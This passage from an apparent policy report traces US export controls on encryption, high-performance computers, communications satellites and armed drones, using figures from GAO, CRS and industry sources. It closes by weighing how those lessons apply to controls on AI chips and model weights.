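An attacker who tries every possible key finds the right one, on average, halfway through. A 40-bit limit thus let foreigners buy encryption that would stop a casual snoop but not an intelligence agency. Soon academics could break it too. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used borrowed time on about 120 computers to break a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days.

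American companies could sell strong encryption at home and a weak version abroad, but making one version for everybody was cheaper. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) quotes a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The study found that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their general-purpose software. If so, the controls also weakened the products that Americans used.

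### Software that had already left

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. From 1992 PGP used IDEA, a Swiss cipher with 128-bit keys. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years on suspicion of exporting munitions without a licence, but dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it could not have removed the copies already abroad.

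US export rules covered encryption software but not printed books. In 1995, MIT Press published a book containing the source code, or human-readable text, of the encryption program PGP, and anyone abroad could buy it and scan the pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version in 1997, which gave them a legally exported copy. The government could hardly have closed this gap without requiring licenses to export books.

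Daniel Bernstein challenged the distinction in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had devised a cipher and wanted to publish a paper about it along with the source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In May 1999 an appeals court panel agreed with her that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. That September the court withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before they did. The case therefore put pressure on the controls but produced no binding appeals ruling against them.

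The Clinton administration tried a compromise in the meantime. In late 1996 it moved export control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they submitted plans to develop encryption with key recovery, a mechanism that lets someone other than the user retrieve the key. They could also export key-recovery products with keys of any length after a single review. The administration hoped companies would then supply the world with strong encryption that police and intelligence agencies could still open.

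Foreign customers were suspicious of American encryption products. A subcommittee that advised the president on encryption exports reported in 1998 that foreign governments and local security companies often told buyers that every American product had a back door for the US government. The subcommittee said these governments and companies had misread US policy, perhaps on purpose. But buyers could not easily check, and US policy openly encouraged recoverable keys, which made the claim believable.

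### What could a foreign buyer get instead?

Hoffman and colleagues tried to count the foreign alternatives to US encryption products by updating a survey that the company Trusted Information Systems had run from April 1993 to December 1997. They posted a call for information on newsgroups and mailing lists, checked trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web, where they found most of the new entries. By May 1999 they had identified 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products in 29 countries at the end of 1997. Britain made 139 of the 805 and Germany made 104. They also found 512 foreign companies that made or distributed such products.

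At least 167 of the 805 products offered ciphers stronger than DES. Of these, 123 used Triple DES, which applies DES three times with two or three keys, and 54 used IDEA. Some products offered several ciphers. For example, Baltimore Technologies, a company based in Ireland, Britain and Australia, sold an add-on called WebSecure to customers whose American browsers had only 40-bit encryption. The add-on diverted their web traffic through its own software, which used 128-bit keys.

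A count of products does not measure how many people used them. The survey gives a market leader and an obscure free program the same weight, and some of the 149 additions may have been older products that earlier searches missed. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average, but they reported no systematic tests. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, which owned PGP.

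These weaknesses matter more for claims about lost sales than for claims about security. A hostile government or a careful criminal needed only one secure foreign product, and even a very sceptical reader would find one among the 167 on the list. A company choosing software for 10,000 office computers also cared about price, support and compatibility, where American products had large advantages. The 1996 Commerce and NSA study found that American software still dominated world markets. It also found that some foreign products were less secure than their labels claimed, though these could still win sales because customers could not judge the strength of a cipher for themselves.

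The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published its own report in 1996. Its committee included people from law, intelligence and computer science, and its chairman, Kenneth Dam, had been deputy secretary of state. According to Hoffman and colleagues' summary, the committee thought widespread private use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm. It recommended that the government allow exports of DES and relax the other controls step by step without abolishing them. The government made its decisive move to loosen the controls more than three years later.

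### Electronic commerce and the rule of January 2000

Online shopping and banking gave millions of people a reason to want encryption. A bank would not put its customers' accounts on the internet protected by a cipher that a researcher could break in a week. The presidential subcommittee called encryption "a checklist item" for business customers, who would refuse a product without it.

Its main example was Brokat, a German company founded in 1994 that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 Brokat had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, but American controls had kept stronger encryption out of American products, and Brokat used that advantage to sell whole banking systems. This is a single case, picked by a body with industry members,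 but it shows how a restriction can cost a country far more business than sales of the restricted item.

Companies took these arguments to Congress. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the PROTECT Act of 1999, a senator who supported the bill said it would permit exports of strong encryption as soon as foreign products matched its strength. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the Senate Commerce Committee approved this bill and House committees approved another, but Congress took no further action on either. The White House announced a new policy on 16 September 1999, before Congress had passed either bill.

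Under the regulations of 14 January 2000, companies could export consumer encryption of any key length to most countries after a single technical review. Programmers could post source code on the internet if they notified the government. The Bureau of Export Administration's (now BIS) *2001 Foreign Policy Report* lists the controls that remained: review before sale, reports after export, and licences that let the government examine sales to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

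It is hard to say which pressure was decisive, because in the months before the announcement the government had lost before the appeals panel, faced hostile bills in both houses and read a new count of foreign products. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) found that only a few countries strictly limited the use of encryption at home, and that international policy was trending towards relaxation. The US government gave up on stopping the general spread of strong encryption but kept a say over sales to the buyers whose messages it most wanted to read.

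### Export-grade ciphers after the rule had gone

In the 1990s, American companies built deliberately weak "export-grade" ciphers into the protocol that secures web connections so that they could sell abroad. One weakness was that the keys a browser and a server use to set up a connection were limited to 512 bits. Keys of this kind must be much longer than those in the table above to be secure, because mathematical shortcuts let an attacker break them without trying every possibility. After January 2000 nobody needed the export versions, but many servers kept supporting them so that old browsers would still work.

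In March 2015, researchers described an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a user and a website could alter their opening messages so that the server sent a weak, export-grade key. Many browsers had a fault that made them accept this key even though they had asked for a strong one. The attacker could then break the key in hours with about $100 of rented computing, and read or change the traffic between the user and the website.

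The Logjam attack, published two months later, used a flaw in the protocol itself to downgrade another method of agreeing keys. It worked on about 8 percent of the million most popular websites that offered secure connections. Because many servers used the same large prime number to agree keys, an attacker could do the slow part of the code-breaking once, in about a week, and then break individual connections in minutes. Both attacks threatened Americans as much as foreigners. The break-even formula does not include this kind of harm, which users were still exposed to fifteen years after the restriction ended.

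### A speed limit that rose almost a thousandfold

The United States restricted exports of fast computers for longer than it restricted encryption software, because codebreakers and nuclear weapons designers needed them. From the early 1990s the government defined a fast computer by its "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This figure describes a machine's raw theoretical speed, but its speed on real problems also depends on its memory and the connections between its parts.

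*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how the limit changed. In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by the risk they posed. The table shows the general limit for 1992 and 1994. From 1996 it shows the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The dates are those of the announcement or the rule.

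| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The limit doubled about once a year over the decade. Military buyers in tier 3 had a lower limit of 2,000 MTOPS from 1996 until the government abolished the separate limit in August 2000. In 2004 ordinary new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. If the 1992 limit had still applied, exporters would have needed a licence to ship any of these computers abroad.

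Foreign competition did little to raise the US speed limit on computer exports. Japan, the only other country with major supercomputer makers, had agreed with the United States in 1984 to coordinate sales. When the United States relaxed its limits on its own in 1993, Japan protested and kept a stricter limit than the Americans wanted. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the audit office's report on the next relaxation, found five foreign competitors, three in Japan and one each in Germany and Britain, whose governments all had similar controls. Russia, China and India also made fast computers, but GAO believed their capabilities were limited. It concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily buy a machine above 2,000 MTOPS from a foreign source without restrictions. GAO's testimony that year, also titled *Export Controls*, added that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign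 rivals in those countries.

### Between the uncontrollable and the useful

Pressure on the computer controls came from the spread of American machines. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned, gives a test for whether a limit on computer speed still makes sense. The test has three premises: some important military problems require fast computers, hostile countries have the scientists and armed forces to work on such problems, and the machines have features that make them controllable. If any premise is false, the case for the control fails.

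The method derives two numbers from the premises. The lower bound is the speed below which no government can keep computers from spreading. A room-sized supercomputer that its manufacturer installs and services is easier to track than a small machine that resellers ship by the thousand and that owners can speed up by adding processors. Goodman and colleagues also allowed up to two years after a product's launch for its market to mature. They put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995.

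The upper bound is the lowest speed above the lower bound at which militarily important uses begin. A higher limit would release machines the government wants to withhold. Goodman and colleagues found a group of research and weapons design tasks that started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations that started at about 10,000. These operations included defence against anti-ship missiles, battlefield surveillance and detailed weather forecasts. A sensible limit in 1995 therefore lay between about 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, depending on how cautious a government wanted to be.

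Goodman and colleagues expected the gap to close soon, with the lower bound reaching 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and passing 16,000 before the end of the decade. On that forecast, uncontrollable computers would be able to handle the easiest design tasks in about two years, and the military operations that started at 10,000 MTOPS by 2000. Harder tasks would still need more powerful machines, which the government could keep controlling even if it raised its limit. But the researchers suspected that most national security uses were already possible on uncontrollable computers, or soon would be. In an extreme case, the designers of the F-22 fighter used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues recommended that the government repeat the whole analysis at least once a year.

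GAO objected that the study gave no empirical support for calling machines at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS uncontrollable. For example, the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand, and the study never estimated what tracking would cost. It also covered only American military uses, because the US government had not systematically collected data on how other countries used fast computers. Officials then used the study selectively. They set the civilian limit for tier 3 at 7,000 MTOPS, which was consistent with the study, but could not explain to GAO why they set the military limit at 2,000, far below the speed the study called uncontrollable.

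### How ordinary chips closed the gap

Supercomputers in the 1980s used specially designed processors that few companies could make. By the late 1990s, engineers could get similar speed by linking many ordinary processors, either inside one machine or across a cluster of computers. Manufacturers sold the parts for office and home use, so export officials could not treat them all as military goods.

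GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) shows how quickly this undermined the limit. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip ran at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. The government expected a 6,100-MTOPS chip that autumn, a machine with four of those chips running at about 24,000, and widely available eight-processor machines running at 26,000 by early 2001. It set the new limit just above these, at 28,000. Yet engineers had already built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. A buyer in a restricted country needed a licence to import a single 30,000-MTOPS machine but not to import the parts for a cluster twice as fast. One Indian institution that the Commerce Department had listed as a weapons proliferation risk was already advertising its own cluster design.

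Clusters were an imperfect substitute for single large machines. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that a cluster is harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software its operators must schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Some military work, such as combining reports from many sources on a battlefield, also runs better on a single large machine. The controls therefore still had some benefit for the United States, since a restricted country that had to use clusters lost time and skilled labour.

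GAO called the control system ineffective and the MTOPS measure outdated. It also criticized how the government justified each increase in the limit. The law required the president to tell Congress about every potential military use of computers up to the new limit. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 such uses up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them above 20,000, but the president's August 2000 report mentioned only 22. In effect, the government estimated the lower bound from the computer industry's sales forecasts and hardly examined the upper bound.

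In January 2002 the government raised the limit again, to 190,000 MTOPS. That was the speed of a popular type of server with 32 Intel Itanium chips, each of which ran at 6,500 MTOPS on its own. IT World Canada's *GAO* reports that the auditors again found that the government had not adequately justified the increase. By June 2006 the government had replaced MTOPS with a new measure, weighted teraflops, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). The control stayed in law by applying to fewer and fewer of the computers people bought.

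American companies argued that they needed foreign sales to pay for the next generation of machines. McLoughlin and Fergusson's figures suggest that this argument was weak in the case of China. In 2004 the United States sold China $780 million worth of computers and components, about 3 percent of American exports of such goods. Sales might have been higher without controls, but by then the limit was so high that it probably affected few buyers. A better reason for relaxing the rule was that licensing common office equipment was absurd. The relaxation of January 1996 cut computer export licences from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in fiscal year 1997.

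### Years of delay

Both controls had serious defenders, who never claimed that the controls would work forever. They argued that a country is still at a disadvantage if it gets a technology late, at greater cost and with less certainty.

The case that controls worked is strongest for computers during the Cold War. Goodman and colleagues judged that the policy had been "effective beyond reasonable expectations", with few known examples of hostile countries secretly acquiring and using Western supercomputers. After the Soviet bloc collapsed, the West found the bloc's technology in a woeful state, though Soviet economic planning must have been partly responsible. The United States also had help from its allies, with whom it coordinated controls from 1949 to 1994 through a committee called CoCom, in which one member could block another's exports. For most of that time only a few supercomputers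 existed, nearly all of them American.

A 1998 Department of Energy study found that faster computers could help China's nuclear weapons programme more than any other it examined, particularly if a treaty banned test explosions and China had to rely on simulations instead. A new nuclear state could design a crude bomb on a personal computer. The control was therefore most useful against a country that already had good test data, a much narrower aim than keeping fast computers from 50 countries.

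Enforcement was patchy. In 1997 American officials learned that a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained 17 computers without a licence. The next year, a subsidiary of IBM pleaded guilty to breaking export law and paid an $8.5 million fine. Inspectors who visited a buyer could confirm where a computer was but not what it calculated, and China did not allow visits until 1998. CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, the sequel to the 1995 Stanford study, concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. It found plenty of military uses, but few that were at once extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country and impossible on computers that country could easily get.

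The defence of the encryption controls is that most people used whatever cipher came with their software, which was usually American, even though strong ciphers were available abroad from the early 1990s. An intelligence agency that can read the traffic of everyone who keeps the default settings learns a lot, even if PGP sometimes defeats it. The Commerce and NSA study found that controls might have discouraged companies from improving their products, which would have been a commercial loss but a gain for the NSA. Outsiders cannot measure this gain because the agencies keep their successes secret. It was probably smallest against the most important targets, since a foreign army or a disciplined terrorist group has more reason than an ordinary user to look for a better cipher.

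### Which lessons apply to AI models?

Model weights are as easy to copy as PGP was, and as hard to recall once posted. But a court may find it harder to treat weights as speech than source code, because weights are billions of numbers that no human can read. Bernstein's argument may therefore not protect people who publish them, which would put a government in a stronger position in this respect than it was in the 1990s.

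Fixed technical limits have caused similar problems for AI controls. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, American rules on AI chips did not fully account for how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips, the same problem that clusters posed earlier. CSET's *A Growing Yard* describes general-purpose processors becoming fast enough to cross a limit meant for specialised AI chips. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights was meant to avoid this by exempting any model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so its lower bound would rise automatically as open-weight models improved. The control had no equivalent of Goodman and colleagues' upper bound, and it did not cover a smaller model that turned out to have a dangerous ability.

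Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, argues that controls on AI software have limited effectiveness and treats DeepSeek as a continuing test case. AI differs from encryption in four ways that make this conclusion less certain than the history might suggest, and one of them is cost. A graduate student could write a good cipher, and by 1999 companies in 35 foreign countries were selling encryption. Training GPT-4 in 2023 took roughly 25,000 specialised processors, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, so only a few foreign developers can produce a rival to the newest models. But once one of them publishes a model's weights, everyone else can download the model without paying to train it.

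Restrictions are also easier to enforce, and to undo cleanly, when a company hosts its AI model instead of distributing copies. Netscape could not take back a browser it had sold, but Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening and later change its safeguards for every user at once. A company that sells a weakened model through an API can withdraw it on the day the rule ends, whereas export-grade ciphers stayed in other people's systems for fifteen years.

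AI also differs in its hardware supply. In the 1990s, computer clusters used the same mass-market parts as office computers, and encryption needed no special hardware. The most advanced AI chips come from a handful of firms in countries that partly coordinate their controls, and a flagship model needs thousands of them. A government can therefore slow a foreign developer by restricting chips, which was never possible with encryption. But chips that are scarce now may become common, as supercomputer speeds did within a few years, so controls that rely on their scarcity need frequent review too.

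Buyers of encryption and users of AI also have different needs. A sound 128-bit cipher from the early 1990s still can't be broken by trying every key, so a customer who had found a good foreign product never needed a better American one. Most AI users would rather have a stronger model next year, which gives the leading country something new to restrict. But some dangerous tasks, such as GLM-5.3's attacks on unpatched browsers, have a fixed level of difficulty, as encryption and the design of the F-22 do.

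## When did a restriction hand the market to foreign suppliers?

American makers of communications satellites and armed drones lost customers to foreign suppliers while under export controls, though it is hard to tell how many of the lost sales the controls caused. When the United States put satellites under its arms export rules in 1999, a European company offered models supposedly free of American parts. When the United States refused to sell armed drones to Middle Eastern governments, several of them bought Chinese ones. Washington relaxed the satellite control in 2014 and the drone control in 2020 and 2025, and foreign competition was a large part of the argument each time. American software and computer companies also warned about foreign rivals during the export controls of the 1990s, but those warnings were mostly forecasts, and the companies kept their lead throughout.

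### A crashed rocket and a change of list

In February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite from the American company Loral crashed shortly after take-off. Engineers from Loral and another American manufacturer, Hughes, reviewed the Chinese investigation without a US licence. The Defense Department concluded that they had very likely led China to the true fault, which alarmed Congress because space rockets and ballistic missiles have much in common. Also in 1996, the government moved commercial communications satellites from the US Munitions List to the Commerce Department's lighter controls. In 1998, Congress passed a law moving them back to the Munitions List, effective 15 March 1999. Hoffner (2020) points out in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that the violations mainly concerned the rocket, which the Commerce licence for the satellite did not cover.

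Satellites now came under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons. An American manufacturer needed approval to ship a satellite and to discuss its technical details with a customer, an insurer or the operators of a ground station. The rules also applied to foreign satellites with American parts. A European company that used one American component needed US permission to re-export the finished satellite, and could not expect permission to launch it from China.

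Customers left far more because of delay and uncertainty than because of refusals. The State Department turned down less than 1 percent of ITAR applications between 2003 and 2006, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). But the average wait for approval of a technical assistance agreement, which lets a company share know-how with foreigners, had grown to over three months.

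The law also made the control unusually hard to undo. The president could raise the export limit on computers without a new law, but only Congress could take satellites off the munitions list. No other product with both civilian and military uses had this status, according to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012).

### Satellites without American parts

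In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, a version of its Spacebus 4000. Buyers could launch it on Chinese rockets, which satellites with controlled American parts could not use. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* puts Alcatel's market share at about 10 percent in 1998 and over 20 percent in 2004. That year leading European firms joined a European Space Agency programme to develop components that only American companies had made.

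Some satellite customers clearly left American suppliers because of US export controls. After 1999 Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to those controls and placed at least six orders with European and Israeli suppliers. In 2003 the Arab operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared licensing delays. Telesat Canada also turned to Astrium. An essay in The Space Review estimates the total American loss since 1999 at $2.5 billion to $6.0 billion. This estimate includes three to six contracts that American companies did not bid on because they expected licensing trouble, and it assumes they would have won them all.

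ITAR-free satellites can explain only part of the European gains. Customers had launched 13 of them by February 2012, according to testimony quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*. The first to launch on a Chinese rocket flew in April 2005, so the pace was about two a year. Operators worldwide ordered 17 commercial communications satellites in 2003 and 12 in 2004. At those rates, ITAR-free models would have taken 11 to 16 percent of the market, and some of their buyers might have chosen a European satellite anyway.

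The satellites also turned out to contain American parts. SpaceNews reported that Aeroflex, an American company, shipped 100 specialised chips to France for the Spacebus 4000 between 2001 and 2003, and that some later went into orbit from China. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, blamed its American suppliers and stopped describing the satellites as "unrestricted", according to SpaceNews. By 2013 it had dropped the range. Part of what looked like a foreign substitute was therefore American technology that the restriction had failed to stop. American satellite manufacturers had lost sales to satellites that contained Aeroflex's chips.

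### How far did the American share fall?

The usual figure for the damage, a fall in the American share of satellite revenue from 63 to 42 percent, comes from the Satellite Industry Association, a trade group. The Air Force Research Laboratory found a smaller fall when it counted satellites in launch data from the Federal Aviation Administration.

| American share of | Before 1999 | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
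|---|---|---|---|
| World satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (from 1996) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (from 1994) | 79% | 65% |
| Those in geostationary orbit only | 72% (from 1994) | 66% | 62% |

The second row includes the large groups of low-orbit satellites that American companies built for the Iridium and Globalstar telephone networks in the late 1990s. Once those networks were complete, the American share would have dropped under any export rule. The third row excludes them by counting only satellites that stay above one point on the equator, the expensive models that European and American companies compete to sell. On that measure, the American share fell by 10 percentage points, about half the fall in revenue share.

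The dates in the revenue series are also misleading, because the trade association records revenue in the year of launch, usually two or three years after a customer orders the satellite. Most of the satellites launched in 1999 and 2000 were therefore ordered before March 1999, under the lighter Commerce controls. Yet the American revenue share fell by 11 points in 1999–2001, more than half the total decline. Many of the satellites counted in the earlier 63 percent share came from orders placed in the early 1990s, when communications satellites were still on the munitions list. Comparing the years before and after 1999 therefore shows little about the rule's effect unless satellites are grouped by order date.

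Hoffner adds that official studies generally stopped their series before the American share recovered. The Congressional Research Service gives a low of under 30 percent in 2008 and a rise to 57 percent in 2009. By 2013 the share had reached 69 percent, while ITAR still applied. This is a serious problem for the claim that the control was steadily destroying the industry, but the revenue series is weak evidence for either side because it includes satellites for the US government. Those accounted for $2.2 billion of the $5.6 billion that American manufacturers earned in 2010. A few expensive military satellites can raise the American share even if no foreign customers return.

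Orders would be a better guide, though the numbers are small. American companies won nine of the 12 commercial communications satellites ordered in 2004 (75 percent), five years into the strict control. In 2015, the first full year after a lighter rule replaced it, they won 11 of 17 (65 percent), according to Reuters' *Satellite industry revenue tops $208 billion in 2015*.

### What else could explain the lost sales?

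Demand for commercial communications satellites collapsed as Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt and the telecommunications boom ended. Customers worldwide ordered only three in 2002. American manufacturers had depended heavily on the boom. The exchange rate probably hurt them too. The euro lost more than a quarter of its dollar value between January 1999 and October 2000, which made European satellites cheaper while operators were ordering many of the satellites launched in 2002 and 2003. The euro had more than recovered by 2004, when American companies won most of the orders.

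Governments own part of many satellite operators and may buy for diplomatic reasons or to support a national industry. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's survey, American companies most often named export controls as a barrier to foreign sales (58 percent of responses), but 16 percent of responses concerned foreign preferences for local products. Europe also had reasons to invest in space that didn't depend on American export policy, including its planned Galileo navigation system.

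A European satellite company gained customers by escaping the rules, but the control also sent business to the European launch company Arianespace. Satellites with American parts could not launch from China, so more of them went to Arianespace. Antonio Fabrizi, the European Space Agency's director of launchers, called it a paradox that the American rules had protected Arianespace, according to SpaceNews.

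Companies' own estimates of their losses are much smaller than the fall in market share would suggest. If American manufacturers had kept 63 percent of the market in 2002–2006, they would have earned about $2.1 billion more a year. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's survey, the whole American space industry attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales to ITAR over four years, or $588 million a year, which is little more than a quarter of the $2.1 billion. The companies had a reason to exaggerate because they wanted looser rules, but they could not count customers who never asked them for a price.

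The Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbied for reform, put lost satellite revenue at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009 in a statement carried by Space Daily (*AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*). That is $1.9 billion a year, close to the loss if the rule caused the entire fall in market share. A later survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), found losses of between $988 million and $2 billion over 2009–2012, or at most $500 million a year.

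### Why did relief take until 2014?

In 2000, before Alcatel had an ITAR-free satellite to sell, members of Congress introduced a bill to return control of satellite exports to the Commerce Department. That bill failed, as did others in 2001 and 2004. Most manufacturers wanted the change, but it meant reversing a decision Congress had made after a scandal about Chinese missiles.

The campaign for reform gained official support with the 2007 survey. A House subcommittee heard the case for reform in April 2009, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates argued for it the following year. In April 2012 the Departments of Defense and State told Congress that the strict control on ordinary communications satellites had no noticeable security benefit, because buyers could get equivalent technology elsewhere. They also called the control counterproductive, because the United States learned less about foreign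 space programmes when their engineers stopped buying American parts.

In early 2013, Congress gave the president authority to stop treating the satellites as weapons under export rules, and the new rules took effect in November 2014. They covered most commercial communications satellites, less capable observation satellites and thousands of types of parts, though the government still treated sensitive military models as weapons. Companies could often export to close allies without an individual licence, but sales to China remained forbidden.

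Hoffner thinks this last condition did more to make reform possible than the ITAR-free satellites did, because a vote for looser rules was no longer a vote to help China. Defence budget cuts had also made the government more eager for its suppliers to find commercial customers. If he is right, foreign competition gave the reformers a good argument, but they won by giving up the market where ITAR-free satellites had the greatest advantage.

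### When is a drone a missile?

The armed-drone case began in 1987, when seven Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members, who apply its guidelines through their own export laws. The strictest category covers unmanned systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members agree to a strong presumption of denial for these exports, meaning they should approve them only rarely. Large drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, which can carry about 1,700 kilograms, fit the definition even though they are designed to return after a flight.

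China is not a member, but its best-known export drones fell below the payload threshold anyway. According to their makers, the CH-4 carries about 350 kilograms and the Wing Loong II about 480. Under the regime's guidelines, even a member could have considered such sales case by case. American policy was stricter than the regime required. In 2014 the United States refused to let Jordan buy the Predator XP, an unarmed drone that General Atomics had designed to stay out of the strictest category.

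Jordan then bought the CH-4. The United Arab Emirates wanted armed American drones but was offered only the unarmed Predator XP, and it bought the Wing Loong as well. Saudi Arabia acquired both Chinese types, and Iraq was using the CH-4 for air strikes by late 2015. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tracks arms transfers from public sources, counted about 280 Chinese combat drones delivered to 17 countries in roughly the decade to 2022, and about a dozen American ones, all for Britain and France.

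These figures show how widely armed drones spread, but they don't measure how many sales General Atomics lost. A Wing Loong reportedly cost one or two million dollars and a Reaper more than fifteen million, so several of China's customers could not have afforded the American aircraft. Others would have failed any American review on human rights grounds. Lost sales were more plausible in the Gulf, where buyers had money and had asked for American drones. In 2020 the State Department proposed selling the Emirates 18 MQ-9Bs, with weapons, equipment and support, for up to $2.97 billion, so refusing even a few buyers could cost the manufacturer a great deal.

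Peer-reviewed research suggests that Chinese supply changed who could get armed drones. In *Who's Prone to Drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) studied which countries sought and obtained them between 1994 and 2019. Until 2010, a country's form of government made no significant difference to its chances of obtaining them. From 2011, when China entered the export market, autocracies became significantly more likely than democracies to do so. This is good evidence that a new supplier opened the market to buyers the United States would not serve. But China may have entered the market for its own commercial and military reasons, so the study does not show that American refusals brought it in.

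The substitutes were often disappointing. In 2019 an American inspector general reported that maintenance problems had left Iraq with only one fully working CH-4 out of more than ten. Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale the same year. But a government that wants to bomb insurgents right away may still choose an unreliable drone if it can't get a better one.

### The rules change in 2020 and 2025

General Atomics and its allies in Congress argued that China was taking customers whom Washington had turned away. In February 2015 Duncan Hunter, a congressman from the San Diego area, where the company is based, urged President Obama to reverse the refusal to sell drones to Jordan. That month the administration published a policy that allowed armed drone exports under strict conditions but still presumed that exports of large systems would be denied. In 2018 the Trump administration made sales easier,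 and an official complained that Chinese copies of American drones were on runways in the Middle East.

The United States also asked the regime's other members to loosen the rule for slow drones. They did not agree, so in July 2020 it reinterpreted the rule on its own to treat drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as part of the less strict category. This removed the presumption of denial for the Reaper. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review large drones much as it reviews crewed military aircraft.

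Buyers did not return immediately after the first reinterpretation. The Emirates suspended talks on their package of fighter jets and drones in December 2021, partly over American conditions on how they could use the equipment. They then bought Turkish drones, and in 2023 Saudi Arabia agreed to buy Turkey's large Akinci drone. Turkey, a member of the missile regime, had tried to buy armed American drones and met resistance in Congress, but it had already begun developing its own by then. So by 2020, American companies had to compete with Turkey as well as China.

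### How long did each step take?

| Step | Satellites | Armed drones |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | March 1999 | Long-standing policy; Jordan refused in 2014 |
| Substitute | On sale in 2002 | Chinese exports from 2011 |
| Lost sales | From 1999 in China; Arabsat in 2003 | About 2013 to 2016 in the Middle East |
| Campaign at home | First bill in 2000; main push 2007–2012 | Mainly 2015 to 2018 |
| Relaxation | November 2014 | July 2020 and September 2025 |

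The steps overlapped. The satellite industry was asking for relief two years before the main substitute went on sale, and Jordan could already buy Chinese drones when the United States refused to sell it American ones. The United States eased its satellite rules about twelve years after the first ITAR-free offer, and first reinterpreted its drone rules nine years after the first Chinese drone exports.

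Politics explains much of that time. Alcatel's share had doubled within five years of the satellite rule, but the rule lasted another decade because only Congress could change it and few members wanted to look soft on China. By contrast, an executive agency could reinterpret the drone rule without new legislation. A control can thus stay in force long after it starts driving customers away, particularly if few people bear the cost and the officials who could lift the control fear blame.

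### Separating diversion from growth

Every estimate of a lost market depends on a claim about what would have happened without the control. A foreign company may gain a sale because the control diverted a buyer from the restricted supplier, or because the company was already growing and would have won the sale anyway. Both increase the foreign share, so a rise in that share isn't enough to show that the control caused it. It is hard to judge how customers responded to the Fable 5 order for the same reason, since Chinese models were gaining users before it.

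One remedy is to compare buyers affected by the control with similar buyers who were not. Suppose foreign suppliers' share rises from 30 to 55 percent among affected buyers and from 30 to 40 percent among the others. Subtracting the second rise from the first leaves 15 points, which is a fair estimate of the share the control diverted to foreign suppliers if that share would otherwise have risen equally in both groups. The satellite rule makes this comparison difficult because it covered foreign buyers everywhere, including allies. American government customers can't serve as the comparison group because they rarely buy foreign satellites.

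Records of individual contracts would help more. They could show whether the customer had asked for an American product, whether the American bid was competitive, and whether a licence was late before the customer chose someone else. The evidence on Arabsat and Jordan comes close to this standard. Also, if a European manufacturer redesigns a product to replace a good American component with a more expensive or less proven European one, and the only benefit is freedom from American rules, those rules probably caused the change.

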